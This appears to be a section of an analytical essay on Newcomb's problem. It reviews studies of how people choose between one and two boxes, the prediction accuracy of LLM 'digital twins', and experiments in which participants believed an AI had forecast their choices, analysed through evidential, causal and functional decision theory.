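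Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, report a similar lack of insight into individuals. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. Earlier tests on this dataset had been encouraging. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) puts the twins' accuracy in those tests at 71.7%, or about 88% of the human retest figure. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared them with their digital twins on 164 outcomes. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic details, 0.734 for models given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

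Random answers do so well because this measure gives credit for being close. On a scale from 1 to 7, a forecast of 6 for someone who answers 5 scores 0.833. Scores are lower when only exact matches count. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used this stricter measure on the Twin-2K-500 questions, and a small OpenAI model got about 56% to 57% of them right from the full record. Replacing the record with a selection of the most relevant evidence raised this to between 62% and 63%.

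AI can predict groups better than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a score of 84.3% for predicting the direction of differences between groups, with half credit when the model predicted no difference. But knowing which group is more likely to do something may not help much in predicting what any one member will do. In the example with groups A and B, the predictor knew exactly how often each group one-boxes and was still right only 77% of the time. Predictions of averages can also be unreliable. The simulations that Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys overestimated the effects of experiments by a median factor of 4.9.

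None of these figures can directly replace r in the formulas for Newcomb's problem. Many of the survey questions have more than two answers, and a forecaster who always gives the most common answer is often right without telling people apart. Correlation is a better guide, and Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.20 between people and their twins. If choices between one box and two boxes were evenly split, and the forecasts were too, that correlation would mean 60% accuracy. A follower of EDT would then one-box for the original prizes, but not for prizes of $1 and $3.

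For FDT, it also matters whether these systems model how people reason. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and Peng and colleagues suspect that their twins rely mostly on demographic stereotypes. Both points suggest that today's forecasts are closer to the nationality case than to a simulation. But a follower of FDT would have to be very confident of this before taking both boxes for the original prizes. At 60% accuracy, the formula above favours one-boxing if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the forecast depends on the person's reasoning.

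## What people chose in the earlier Newcomb experiments

A predictor that works from statistics needs data on how often people take one box. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* quotes Nozick's 1969 remark that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people "seem to divide almost evenly" on what it is. Later studies have rarely found an even split. The share of one-boxers has ranged from 34% to 89%, and some of this variation seems to come from how researchers presented the problem.

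### Magazine readers and a first controlled study

Martin Gardner described the puzzle in his Scientific American column in July 1973, and so many readers wrote in that he asked Nozick to go through the letters. Nozick's report fills most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). In the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 readers favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended cheating, and four argued that such a predictor could not exist.

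Greene, Latham and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, give a larger total of 652 responses, with 483 people (74%) choosing one box. That total does not appear in Nozick's report, where he mentions only "more than 650 pages of letters". In his own count, 71% of the readers who picked a side chose one box, so the two percentages are fairly close. Both are weak evidence about the general public, because readers chose whether to write and had just read an argument for each choice.

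The letters are more useful for the reasons readers gave in them. Many one-boxers calculated expected values and said they would take one box if the predictor's accuracy was at least 0.5005. Several readers said that if anyone could set up the problem as described, we might have to accept that a choice can affect the past. Some would try to settle on one box, but only if the predictor made its forecast after they had started thinking about the problem. A few of these hoped to change their minds at the last minute. The novelist Isaac Asimov would have taken both boxes as a gesture in favour of free will. So a count of one-boxers includes some people who reason as EDT recommends and others who think, rightly or wrongly, that they can influence the forecast.

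MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. Greene and colleagues point out that the sample was very small and that participants may have thought their choice affected the earlier prediction.

### Shafir and Tversky's computer program

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, the psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992) tried to make that misunderstanding less likely by using an ordinary computer program as the predictor. Their 40 participants first spent most of a session answering several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

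The Newcomb problem came last. Neal quotes the instructions, which told participants that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their choice. Box A held 20 points and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. Participants also read that 92% of people who took only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of people who took both. For someone who believed these figures, the evidential values were:

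- One-boxing: 0.92 × 250 = 230 points
- Two-boxing: 0.17 × 250 + 20 = 62.5 points

Under causal decision theory, taking both boxes was worth 20 points more than taking one. Of the 40 participants, 65% took one box and 35% took both. Because the sample was so small, the true share of one-boxers could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly four fifths.

Shafir and Tversky's program was fictional. They later calculated that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. But with these prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 54%, so it would still do so with a considerably less accurate rule.

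Neal also argues that the task was not a true Newcomb problem. The prizes were worth around a dollar, so participants may have cared about something other than the money, such as seeing whether the program could be fooled. With so little at stake, they may also have accepted the program's record uncritically. They spent little time deliberating, although the puzzle is supposed to allow plenty, and nobody knows whether they thought the record applied to them personally. Neal regards the false claim about the program and the unequal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers as lesser problems.

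Ahmed objects on different grounds, suspecting that participants thought the program detected their initial inclinations. If so, they could notice those inclinations themselves, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes, as in Eells's argument. Neal agrees that this would follow but sees little reason to think participants understood the program that way. Neal's own points about stakes and time seem stronger. Because of them, it is unsafe to assume that the 65% had thought the problem through and sided with EDT.

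### Quasi-magical thinking

Shafir and Tversky saw no good reason to take one box if the choice could not affect the past. They explained the result by what they called quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as though they could influence something they know they cannot. If asked, these people would deny having this power, unlike people engaged in ordinary magical thinking.

Their main evidence came from the prisoner's dilemmas. In some rounds, participants knew the other player's move before choosing their own. They cooperated less often in these rounds than when they didn't know it, even when the other player had cooperated. Reciprocity can't explain this, since people who like to return a favour should cooperate most when they know they have received one. A more plausible explanation is that people feel their own cooperation might bring about the other player's, and lose this feeling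 once they know the other's move.

Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, turn a similar idea into a mathematical model for games between two people. Each player assigns a probability α to the other player doing whatever they do themselves, and 1 − α to the other player choosing independently. The model extends naturally to Newcomb's problem. With S and L again as the sure and large prizes, and p as the probability of a full box if the forecast is independent of the choice, the expected values are:

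- One-boxing: αL + (1 − α)pL
- Two-boxing: (1 − α)pL + S

One-boxing is better when α is greater than S/L. This threshold is 0.1% for the original prizes and 8% for Shafir and Tversky's points, so a slight tendency to think this way is enough to make someone give up the sure prize.

Daley and Sadowski treat magical thinking as an error, but they note that in their games it leads to the same choices as evidential reasoning. CDT can also lead to one-boxing. Greene and colleagues cite the philosopher Dilip Ninan's argument that anyone facing Newcomb's problem should assign some small probability to their choice causally affecting the boxes. If α is that probability, the formulas above give CDT's values for the two acts, and CDT recommends one-boxing when α exceeds the same 0.1% threshold. A person who takes one box could therefore be following EDT, thinking quasi-magically, or following CDT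 with a slight doubt about how the predictor works.

### How philosophers answer

Professional philosophers, by contrast, lean towards taking both boxes. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31.2% towards taking one, while the rest were undecided, unfamiliar with the problem or held some other view. The blog post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives figures from an earlier round. Of 931 philosophy faculty members, 292 favoured two boxes and 198 favoured one. Of 217 philosophy undergraduates, 35 favoured two boxes, 40 favoured one, and almost two thirds gave some other answer. Specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes more strongly than faculty as a whole.

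Studying the arguments may persuade people to take both boxes, or people who already find two-boxing natural may be more likely to stay in the field. The surveys cannot separate these explanations because they compare different people at different stages of their training.

### Two experiments with opposite majorities

Based on the earlier studies, Greene and colleagues expected most non-philosophers to take one box. They ran two online experiments in the United States with larger samples than those of MacCrimmon and Larsson or Shafir and Tversky, and gave participants no arguments for either choice.

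In both experiments, participants imagined being on a game show where the host offers them $1,000. Before the show, a machine predicted whether they would take the money. If it predicted they would refuse, a million dollars went into their bank account, which they cannot check until later. The machine has made two million predictions and has never been wrong. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing.

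In the first experiment, 84 of 99 participants (85%) refused the $1,000. In the second, only 31 of 92 (34%) did. There were three differences between the experiments:

- The second version of the story had an extra sentence explaining that the machine collects information about contestants before they arrive and bases its predictions on that.
- Participants in the first experiment answered two comprehension questions, both about what they would receive if the machine was right. In the second there were four questions, which also covered what they would receive if it was wrong.
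- The researchers recruited the first group through Amazon Mechanical Turk and the second through Prolific, two websites that offer people small paid tasks.

They also excluded 71% of the people they recruited in each experiment (244 of 343 in the first and 228 of 320 in the second). These people had failed attention checks, had not followed the instructions, or had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. Some of the questions were about a separate story involving a pill, so a person could understand the Newcomb problem and still be excluded.

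The exclusions make it harder to compare the results. To stay in the second experiment, participants had to work out what would happen if the machine made a mistake. If people who can do this are also more inclined to take the $1,000, the stricter test would by itself have raised the share of two-boxers. The prizes were also imaginary. Participants received $1 in the first experiment and $1.50 in the second, whatever they chose. Shafir and Tversky's participants had something at stake, though too little to satisfy Neal.

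### Why the majority changed

The extra sentence was meant to rule out backwards causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. Someone who thinks the machine sees the future has a causal reason to refuse the $1,000. But Greene and colleagues doubt that this sentence accounted for most of the difference, because Shafir and Tversky had given a similar explanation of their program and most of their participants still took one box.

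They think the comprehension questions mattered more. The two questions in the first experiment drew attention only to cases where the machine is right, when people who refuse get a million dollars and people who accept get $1,000. The four questions in the second experiment also made people consider cases where it is wrong. That may have helped them see that their choice could not change whether the million was already in their account.

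The researchers therefore suggest an alternative to quasi-magical thinking, which is that people use a rule of thumb, probably without noticing, that treats two things as causally connected if they are very strongly correlated. This rule usually works well, but it would mislead people when a machine has been right two million times in a row, unless something reminds them that the money does not depend on their choice.

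In both explanations, people act as if they could affect the money without believing that they can. But Shafir and Tversky emphasise uncertainty about the outcome, and participants in both online experiments were equally uncertain about their bank balance, so uncertainty alone cannot explain why the majority changed. The rule of thumb at least suggests how the extra questions could have had an effect.

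The evidence for this rule is still indirect. Neither experiment measured whether participants thought their choice could affect the money, and all three differences were introduced at once. The four questions may also have created a bias. One required people to work out the payoff for taking the $1,000 after the machine had predicted a refusal, which is $1,001,000. That is the largest prize in the story, and the machine's record suggests that nobody has ever won it. Drawing attention to it could tempt people to take the $1,000 without improving their understanding of the causal point.

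People's choices depend on how the problem is presented, so it is hard to give a single figure for how often they one-box. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Shafir and Tversky's results to test how well language models imitate human participants. A model that reproduces their 65% one-boxing rate has matched people's choices in one version of the problem, and might not match them in others.

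### Preferring an act and preferring the news of it

Greene and colleagues also wanted to know whether two-boxers reason like causal decision theorists. Joyce, for example, distinguishes between an act's efficacy, which is how much good it brings about, and its auspiciousness, which is how good it would be to learn that one had done it. In Newcomb's problem, he recommends taking both boxes because that act has greater efficacy. But he accepts that taking only one box is more auspicious, because people who do so are almost certainly rich. He thinks this conflict explains why people feel torn.

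After participants made their choice, the researchers asked them to imagine waking up the next morning, after a night out, unable to remember what they had decided. Participants then said which decision they would prefer to learn they had made.

| | Preferred to learn they had taken the $1,000 | Preferred to learn they had refused it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: took the $1,000 | 9 | 6 |
| First experiment: refused it | 8 | 76 |
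| Second experiment: took the $1,000 | 56 | 5 |
| Second experiment: refused it | 1 | 30 |

Only 11 of the 76 two-boxers in the two experiments hoped to learn that they had refused the money. Most would have hoped for this if they had reasoned as Joyce does. This result undercuts the idea that ordinary people take both boxes because they understand the difference between causing a good outcome and receiving good news.

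The answers don't fit EDT either. Jeffrey held that there is no real difference between preferring an act and preferring the news of it, and most two-boxers gave the same answer to both questions. But given the machine's record, anyone who learns that they took the $1,000 also learns that they almost certainly did not get the million. A person who ignored the record would give the two-boxers' answers, since they would see only an extra $1,000 in both cases. Alternatively, some people may have wanted to be consistent, or may have taken the second question to mean whether they stood by their choice.

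The pill story tested another possible explanation. Many people prefer pleasures to be in the future and pains to be in the past, and two-boxers likewise tend to dismiss the contents of the box as already settled. Greene and colleagues therefore expected two-boxers to show this bias towards the future more often. They found no such link. In the second experiment, 38% of two-boxers and 42% of one-boxers had the bias.

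### Whether popular intuitions support a theory

Greene and colleagues consider an argument that would use people's choices to support EDT:

1. Taking one box reveals an evidential intuition.
2. If most people have a certain intuition about decisions, that is a reason to adopt a theory that agrees with it.
3. Most people take one box.
4. So there is a reason to adopt EDT.

They reject premise 3 because of their second experiment. That seems right, but the same evidence gives no better support for CDT if one argues that most people take both boxes. They also conclude that people's intuitive judgements agree with CDT, because people take one box when they assume a causal connection and both when they do not. The experimenters did not measure what participants believed about causes, so this conclusion goes beyond their data.

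Premise 1 is doubtful for other reasons. EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing, so the choice alone cannot show which theory a person's intuition supports. Researchers could learn more by giving the same people the smoking case, where the two theories disagree. Ninan argues that people don't have evidential intuitions in medical cases like that one, even though these cases have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. But an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky (1984) suggests that some people do. As Arad describes it, participants in a medical test chose actions that would lead to a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, although the actions could not affect their health.

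The most basic disagreement is about premise 2. Nozick later argued that a good theory should combine causal and evidential reasoning, partly because Newcomb's problem elicits both kinds of intuition. Others reply that people make systematic mistakes in many kinds of decision, so a majority could be wrong. *How to not do decision theory backwards* argues that intuitions about particular cases do not directly justify a theory. It adds that if they did, differences between people's intuitions would seem to imply there is no objective fact about which theory is right.

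Even someone who gives intuitions no weight can use these studies to check what theorists say about ordinary people. If people take one box because they think their choice affects the money, CDT would recommend the same choice to anyone who shared that belief. Their mistake would then be about how the predictor works, and not the irrational choice that a causal theorist might accuse most of them of making.

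## The Carnegie Mellon experiments with an AI predictor

In the earlier experiments, the predictor was a fictional computer program or a machine that the researchers barely described. Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado instead told people that an AI had predicted their choice. They ran four studies through Carnegie Mellon University, with 1,305 participants in total, and reported them in 2026 in a paper first titled *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*. More than 40% of people who faced the AI took only one box, compared with 15% to 26% of those who faced a random device.

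The forecasts in these studies were part of the set-up, and no AI made them. The results are therefore about what people do when they think an AI has predicted their choices, not whether an AI could predict them. Naito and Shirado recruited all participants through Prolific and preregistered each study, filing their plans before collecting data.

| | Date | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
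| Robot study | February 2025 | 200 | One choice of boxes, facing a robot or a random wheel |
| Interview study | December 2025 to January 2026 | 601 | One choice of boxes, in some cases after a chatbot interview |
| Five-round study | January 2026 | 201 | Five choices of boxes, facing an AI whose forecast never changed |
| Vignette study | March 2026 | 303 | Three imaginary everyday decisions |

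### A sure dollar and a possible three

Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the predictor expected the participant to open only Box B, and nothing if it expected them to open both. Participants also received $3 for about 15 minutes, so the boxes could more than double their pay. Neal had criticised Shafir and Tversky's experiment because its prizes were worth only around a dollar. Participants who opened only Box B gave up only a dollar here too, but that was a third of their basic payment.

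In the robot study, half the participants saw a picture of a robot whose eyes followed their mouse cursor, and the other half saw a random picker wheel. Both groups had to move the cursor over the picture, or click on it, until a progress bar filled up, and then make their choice. Of the 100 people who saw the robot, 41 took only Box B, compared with 26 of the 100 who saw the wheel.

The wheel is a useful comparison because none of the three theories recommends one-boxing against it. If the wheel matches people's choices half the time, one-boxing has an evidential value of $1.50 and two-boxing $2.50. The 26 people who took one box anyway may have misunderstood the rules, clicked carelessly or felt lucky. Some of the 41 who one-boxed against the robot presumably did so for the same reasons.

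The "AI" in this study always forecast one-boxing, so Box B always contained the $3. Everyone who took both boxes left with $4.

### A chatbot that claimed to know

The interview study dropped the staring robot and divided people into four groups, two facing an AI and two facing a random generator. In each pair, one group went straight to the boxes and the other first spent some time with the predictor.

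Participants who interacted with the AI had eight exchanges with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It began by asking about the last expensive thing they had bought and why they had chosen it. In later questions, it connected the purchase to planning, luck and regret, and asked whether they would flip a coin to double its value or lose it. The chatbot finished by describing their personality and telling them it knew what they would do next, without saying what. Naito and Shirado had instructed it to make people feel understood and predicted. Participants in the matching random group watched ten trial draws and saw the results.

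The interview had no detectable effect on one-boxing. The rate was 42% among people who had talked to the chatbot and 45% among those who had not, a difference easily explained by chance. It was 15.3% in both random groups. If people were judging how much the predictor could know about them, giving it eight personal answers should have made some difference. Hearing that an AI had made a prediction seems to have been enough to make more people one-box.

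Naito and Shirado combined the two studies and found an odds ratio of 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. This means the odds of one-boxing, the number of people who one-boxed divided by the number who didn't, were 3.39 times as high with the AI. The share of people who one-boxed rose by a smaller factor, about 2.4, from 18% to 43% across both studies.

The pooled figure also combines two quite different results. The odds ratio is about 2.0 in the robot study and 4.3 in the interview study, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. This method of pooling is meant for studies that estimate the same effect, which is doubtful here. One-boxing against the AI was almost equally common in both studies, but in the comparison group it was 26% in the robot study and 15.3% in the interview study. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on which random device people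 faced and how the researchers presented it.

### What one-boxing cost

According to the paper, the AI's presence reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. Both figures follow from the share of one-boxers and an assumption about the forecasts. Let f be the share of people facing the AI who one-boxed.

- If the AI always forecasts one-boxing, Box B is always full. One-boxers get $3 and two-boxers $4, so the average is 4 − f dollars. Compared with the $4 that everyone could have had, the loss is f/4.
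- If the AI always forecasts two-boxing, Box B is always empty. One-boxers get nothing and two-boxers $1, so the average is 1 − f dollars. Compared with the $1 that everyone could have had, the loss is f.

The percentages imply that 172 of the 401 people who faced the AI in the two studies took one box, so f is 42.9% and f/4 is 10.7%. The average loss is 43 cents per person in both cases. These two percentages differ only because people could have earned four times as much when Box B was full.

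Only part of this loss is due to the AI. With the same fixed forecasts, the 18% who one-boxed against a random device would have lost 4.5% or 18% of their possible earnings, so the AI accounts for about 6 percentage points of the loss in the first case and 25 in the second.

The calculation also depends on the forecasts being fixed. If they are, a person's choice tells them nothing about Box B, and anyone who knew this would take both boxes under all three theories. The comparison changes if the AI can really predict people:

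| Forecasts | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxing | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| Always two-boxing | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Right 62% of the time | $1.86 | $2.14 |
| Right 80% of the time | $2.40 | $1.60 |

With a predictor that is 62% accurate, one-boxers end up 28 cents poorer on average than two-boxers. At 80% accuracy they end up 80 cents richer, although a causal decision theorist will point out that each of them still left a dollar behind. The experiments establish that people lose money by one-boxing against a fake predictor. Whether they would lose money against a real one depends on its accuracy and on an old dispute over whether to compare one-boxers with two-boxers or with what they themselves would have received by taking both boxes.

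### Whether people's beliefs justified their choice

With these prizes, one-boxing is rational under EDT only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. In the interview study, Naito and Shirado asked people to imagine playing the task 100 times and to estimate how often the prediction would match the choice they had just made. The average answer was about 62 times. This is below the EDT threshold, so the average belief does not justify one-boxing under any of the three theories.

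But the average doesn't show how many people followed EDT's recommendation. Suppose that 43% of people thought the AI was right 80% of the time and the other 57% thought it was right 48% of the time. The average would still be about 62%, and if the first group one-boxed and the second two-boxed, everyone would be doing what EDT recommends. If everyone had answered 62%, every one-boxer would be going against it. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how many one-boxers individually gave answers above 67%.

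Even that would not settle it, because each person estimated the accuracy only for the choice they had made, and EDT also requires the accuracy for the other choice. A one-boxer who answers 80 might think that the AI can tell one-boxers from two-boxers, or that it predicts one-boxing for nearly everyone. In the second case, Box B is probably full whatever they choose, and they should take both boxes.

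Participants also scored the AI after making their choice. Someone who has just given up a dollar may give the AI a higher score to make sense of that choice, in which case the choice caused the belief rather than resulting from it.

FDT's condition for one-boxing is stricter because it also depends on how the AI makes its forecast. Under the earlier formula for a predictor that sometimes models a person's reasoning and otherwise relies on a trait, FDT never favours one-boxing at 62% accuracy with these prizes. At 80% accuracy, it favours one-boxing only if the person is more than about 56% confident that the forecast came from a model of how they reason. Answering eight questions about money and regret might give someone that impression, but moving a cursor over a robot seems less likely to.

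The results bear on a disagreement between Nozick and Neal. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that everybody would take both boxes if it were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take one. With the original prizes, this would make sense to an evidential theorist, because 60% is far above the threshold for one-boxing. Naito and Shirado's participants estimated the predictor's accuracy at close to 60% on average and faced prizes much less favourable to one-boxing, yet they still one-boxed more than 40% of the time. Neal seems to be right about what people do, though perhaps not because they are calculating evidential values.

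### Why people believe such forecasts

People can find a forecast about themselves convincing without evidence that it is accurate. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people fill in assessments and play a simulated investment game. Participants then read invented forecasts of their own investing behaviour, which supposedly came from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology, and rated them on a scale from 1 to 7.

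People in the statistical model's baseline group, who had received good news, rated the AI forecast's validity at 5.1. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, while personality psychology scored about the same as the AI. Bad news lowered the validity rating by 1.19 points. People apparently cared more about whether a forecast was flattering than about whether it came from AI or astrology.

People who believed the AI also tended to believe the other two sources, though some of the correlation between the three ratings may arise only because some people rate everything highly. Belief in the paranormal and a positive attitude towards AI were both associated with higher ratings for the AI. The difference between the lowest and highest scores on the paranormal scale was associated with an increase of about 1.6 points. The researchers had expected analytical thinkers to find the AI more credible than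 astrology, but they found no clear evidence of this.

This helps to explain how people could believe that a robot had predicted their choices when it had measured nothing. But Lee and colleagues asked only what people thought of the forecasts, whereas Naito and Shirado's participants had to pay a dollar to act on their belief.

### Job interviews, phone plans and freelance work

The vignette study set the problem in imagined situations outside the laboratory. Each of the 303 participants read three stories and received a fixed payment whatever they chose.

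In the first story, a job seeker has interviewed at one company and is then invited to interview at another that is equally attractive. The first company has already decided whether to make an offer, and it makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not pursue other interviews. Declining the second interview corresponds to one-boxing.

In the second story, a phone company gives a cheaper plan to customers it expects to use little data. It has already decided who gets which plan this year when a free 5GB coupon appears on the customer's phone. In the third, a freelancer can apply for only a well-paid task, or for both that task and a badly paid one they are certain to get. The platform has already given priority for the well-paid task to people it expected to apply for nothing else.

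Each participant read one story in which an AI made the prediction, one in which human experts did, and one with no predictor. Naito and Shirado varied which story they used for each condition. Both kinds of predictor made people more likely to give up the sure benefit, and the human experts had the larger effect.

A random wheel is not an AI and also does not predict anything, so the studies with boxes cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of being predicted at all. The vignettes suggest that much of the effect comes from being predicted. Lee and colleagues' finding that personality psychology was as convincing as AI also suggests this. The title of the paper's first version puts more emphasis on AI than this evidence supports.

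The stories also introduce motives that the boxes exclude. A company that rewards people for not interviewing elsewhere shows candidates what it wants from them. Some may decline the second interview out of loyalty, or because they worry that their future employer will find out. The story rules out any effect on the offer, but not on how a manager will treat them once they start work. People may feel more loyalty or worry towards a human manager than towards an AI, which could partly explain why the human experts had more influence.

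A smaller problem is that the version of the job story without a predictor still refers to a decision "based on this prediction", although it has not mentioned a prediction. This may have confused some readers, and it makes that version a less clean baseline for the comparison.

FDT's recommendation in these stories depends on how the AI makes its predictions. The phone company's AI uses demographic details and past usage. A customer's decision about the coupon probably has little to do with either, so FDT recommends claiming it, as CDT does. The freelance platform's AI supposedly builds psychological models of its users, so FDT could recommend applying only for the better task. EDT's recommendation depends on the accuracy of the predictions, which is not given in any of the stories.

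### The model of "internal coherence"

Naito and Shirado think that people who one-box treat their own action as already tied to the prediction. To make this precise, they distinguish between the action a person anticipates taking and the one they actually take, and define two quantities:

- p, the perceived accuracy, is the probability that the prediction matches the action the person anticipates.
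- q, the internal coherence, is the probability that the action they take matches the one they anticipated.

For someone who sees no connection between their anticipated action and their final choice, Box B is equally likely to be full whichever choice they make. The prediction may match what they anticipated, but they can still do something else at the last moment. The causal calculation therefore gives one-boxing an advantage of −S, where S is the sure prize of one dollar, whatever the value of p.

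Now suppose that someone takes it for granted that they will do what they anticipate. Their choice then reveals what they anticipated, and so what the AI probably predicted. This is the evidential calculation, in which the advantage of one-boxing is 2pL − L − S. A later version of the paper accordingly describes the model as a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning. The probability that a person one-boxes is

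q × σ(τ(2pL − L − S)) + (1 − q) × σ(−τS)

The function σ turns an advantage into a probability between 0 and 1, and τ sets how strongly people respond to that advantage. The researchers took p from each person's own estimate. Each person chose only once, so the researchers could not measure q for each person. Instead, they estimated one value for everyone who faced the AI and another for everyone who faced the random generator.

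The estimate of q was 0.68 for the AI (95% interval 0.43 to 0.93) and 0.44 for the random generator (0.08 to 0.84), but the intervals overlapped over most of their length. The posterior probability that coherence was higher with the AI was 82.6%, which Naito and Shirado acknowledge is not decisive. The experiments show that the AI increased one-boxing, but not that it did so by making people feel more bound to their anticipated choice.

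The figure for the random generator is especially uninformative. The researchers' prior, the range of values they considered plausible before seeing the data, was centred on 0.5 with a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.91, and the data barely narrowed it. This is because when p is one half, 2pL − L − S equals −S, so the evidential and causal calculations give the same answer. If someone thinks a random generator will match them half the time, their choice can't show which calculation they used.

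A further difficulty is that the mixture model fits only slightly better than full coherence. Naito and Shirado scored four models on how well they predicted choices they had not been fitted to, with lower scores being better. Random choice scored 830, purely causal reasoning 729, full coherence 716, and the mixture 713. The purely causal model had little chance of fitting best, because it gives everyone the same probability of one-boxing and so could not reproduce the gap between the AI and the random generator, whatever caused it.

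A much simpler description does better than all four. Suppose we ignore people's beliefs and merely assign one rate of one-boxing to those who faced the AI and another to those who faced the random generator. The percentages correspond to 131 one-boxers out of 301 and 46 out of 300. On the same scale this gives

−2 × (131 ln 0.435 + 170 ln 0.565 + 46 ln 0.153 + 254 ln 0.847) ≈ 669

With an allowance of about 4 points for fitting two rates, the score is around 673, which is 40 points better than the mixture's. The two rates don't explain why the AI made a difference, but a theory that does explain it should predict the choices at least as well as the two rates do. The mixture predicts them less well, which suggests that stated accuracy and coherence, as the researchers measured them, miss much of what the AI changed.

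### Five rounds against a forecast that never changed

The five-round study tested whether people would stop deferring to the AI once they had seen its predictions fail. The AI always predicted one-boxing for 100 participants and two-boxing for the other 101. In each round, participants chose, estimated the AI's accuracy, and then saw what was in Box B. Their bonus was the average of their earnings over the five rounds.

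Among participants for whom the forecast had been wrong five times, 30.6% still took one box. Each group got the same forecast in every round, so it could be wrong every time only for someone who kept making the same choice. A person who kept taking one box when the forecast was two boxes would win nothing in any round, although Box A offered a dollar each time.

It is unclear how much of this persistence is due to the AI, because the study had no group that faced a random device. In the robot and interview studies, 26% and 15.3% of people one-boxed against such a device, so some of the 30.6% would probably have one-boxed without any AI. The people who saw five failures were also not a random sample, because their own choices made the forecasts fail.

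Over the five rounds, the share of choices that matched the forecasts rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came from changes in participants' behaviour, but to an observer it would look as though the AI was getting to know them. Those who one-boxed against the two-box forecast found Box B empty, and many of them switched to taking both boxes, which made the forecast correct. In this group, the odds of one-boxing fell by about a quarter with each round.

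In the other group, one-boxing hardly changed, even though people could have raised their winnings from $3 to $4 by taking both boxes. A one-boxer in this group finds $3 in Box B and learns that the AI was right again, just as they would if it were an excellent predictor. They never find out that the $3 would have been there even if they had taken both boxes. Someone who takes both boxes sees immediately that the AI was wrong, and gets $4.

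A forecast is self-fulfilling when people's response to it helps to make it true. This could happen in two ways in these experiments. In the five-round study, people responded to the contents of the box, as they might have learned to do with any box that was always empty. In the single-choice studies, they responded only to the belief that an AI had made a forecast. A machine that always forecasts one-boxing uses no information about the person choosing, yet its accuracy would have more than doubled, from about 18% among people facing a random device to about 43% among those who thought it was an AI.

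The same reputation would lower the accuracy of a machine that always forecasts two-boxing from 82% to 57%. So belief in a predictor makes a forecast more likely to come true only if the belief encourages the predicted choice.

This makes a real predictor harder to build, because its announced accuracy can affect the choices it has to predict. Neal considers the possibility that a predictor announced as 70% accurate would be right only 65% of the time, that one announced as 65% accurate would be right only 60% of the time, and so on down to 50%. He thinks this is unlikely, because people who trust the predictor less may take both boxes more often without becoming harder to predict.

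### Other explanations

Naito and Shirado interpret their results as evidence that people treat AI as an authority on their own future behaviour, and that this can narrow the choices they consider. They say more than 40% of participants treated it this way. That seems too high, since between 15% and 26% of people one-boxed when there was no prediction. If the same share of the AI groups would have one-boxed anyway, the AI changed the choice of about a quarter of participants.

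One alternative explanation is a taste for risk, but someone who likes risk and understands the rules has no reason to prefer one box. Taking both boxes involves the same gamble with a dollar added. For any given accuracy r, each choice has two possible payoffs $3 apart, with variance 9r(1 − r). People who see one-boxing only as giving up a certain dollar for a possible three might prefer it for the risk, but this would apply to the random device too. The chatbot's questions about coin flips and luck could have encouraged such thinking, yet the people who answered them did not one-box more often.

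Misunderstanding is harder to rule out. The comparison with a random device controls for confusion about the payoffs, which should affect all the groups, but not for a misunderstanding that applies only to the AI. People may suspect that an AI can revise its forecast while they are choosing, especially if its eyes are following their cursor. Shafir and Tversky anticipated this worry and had participants tell the person in charge what they preferred before pressing a key to see the result. Naito and Shirado's participants chose by clicking buttons on a web page, where it is hard to be sure that the forecast came first.

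One-boxing could be good causal reasoning for someone with this suspicion. Under CDT, anyone who sees more than a one in three chance that the box will be filled to match their choice should one-box, given these prizes. That is a lot of suspicion, and the participants had passed a comprehension check. But the experimenters were in fact deceiving them about the AI, so distrust would not have been foolish.

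Some participants may have been trying to outguess the AI, but doing so for money cannot explain the increase in one-boxing. A participant who expected the AI to have predicted one-boxing would gain a dollar by taking both boxes, and one who expected it to have predicted two-boxing would get nothing by taking only one. Outguessing could explain the increase only if participants thought the AI had predicted two-boxing and cared more about proving it wrong than about a dollar.

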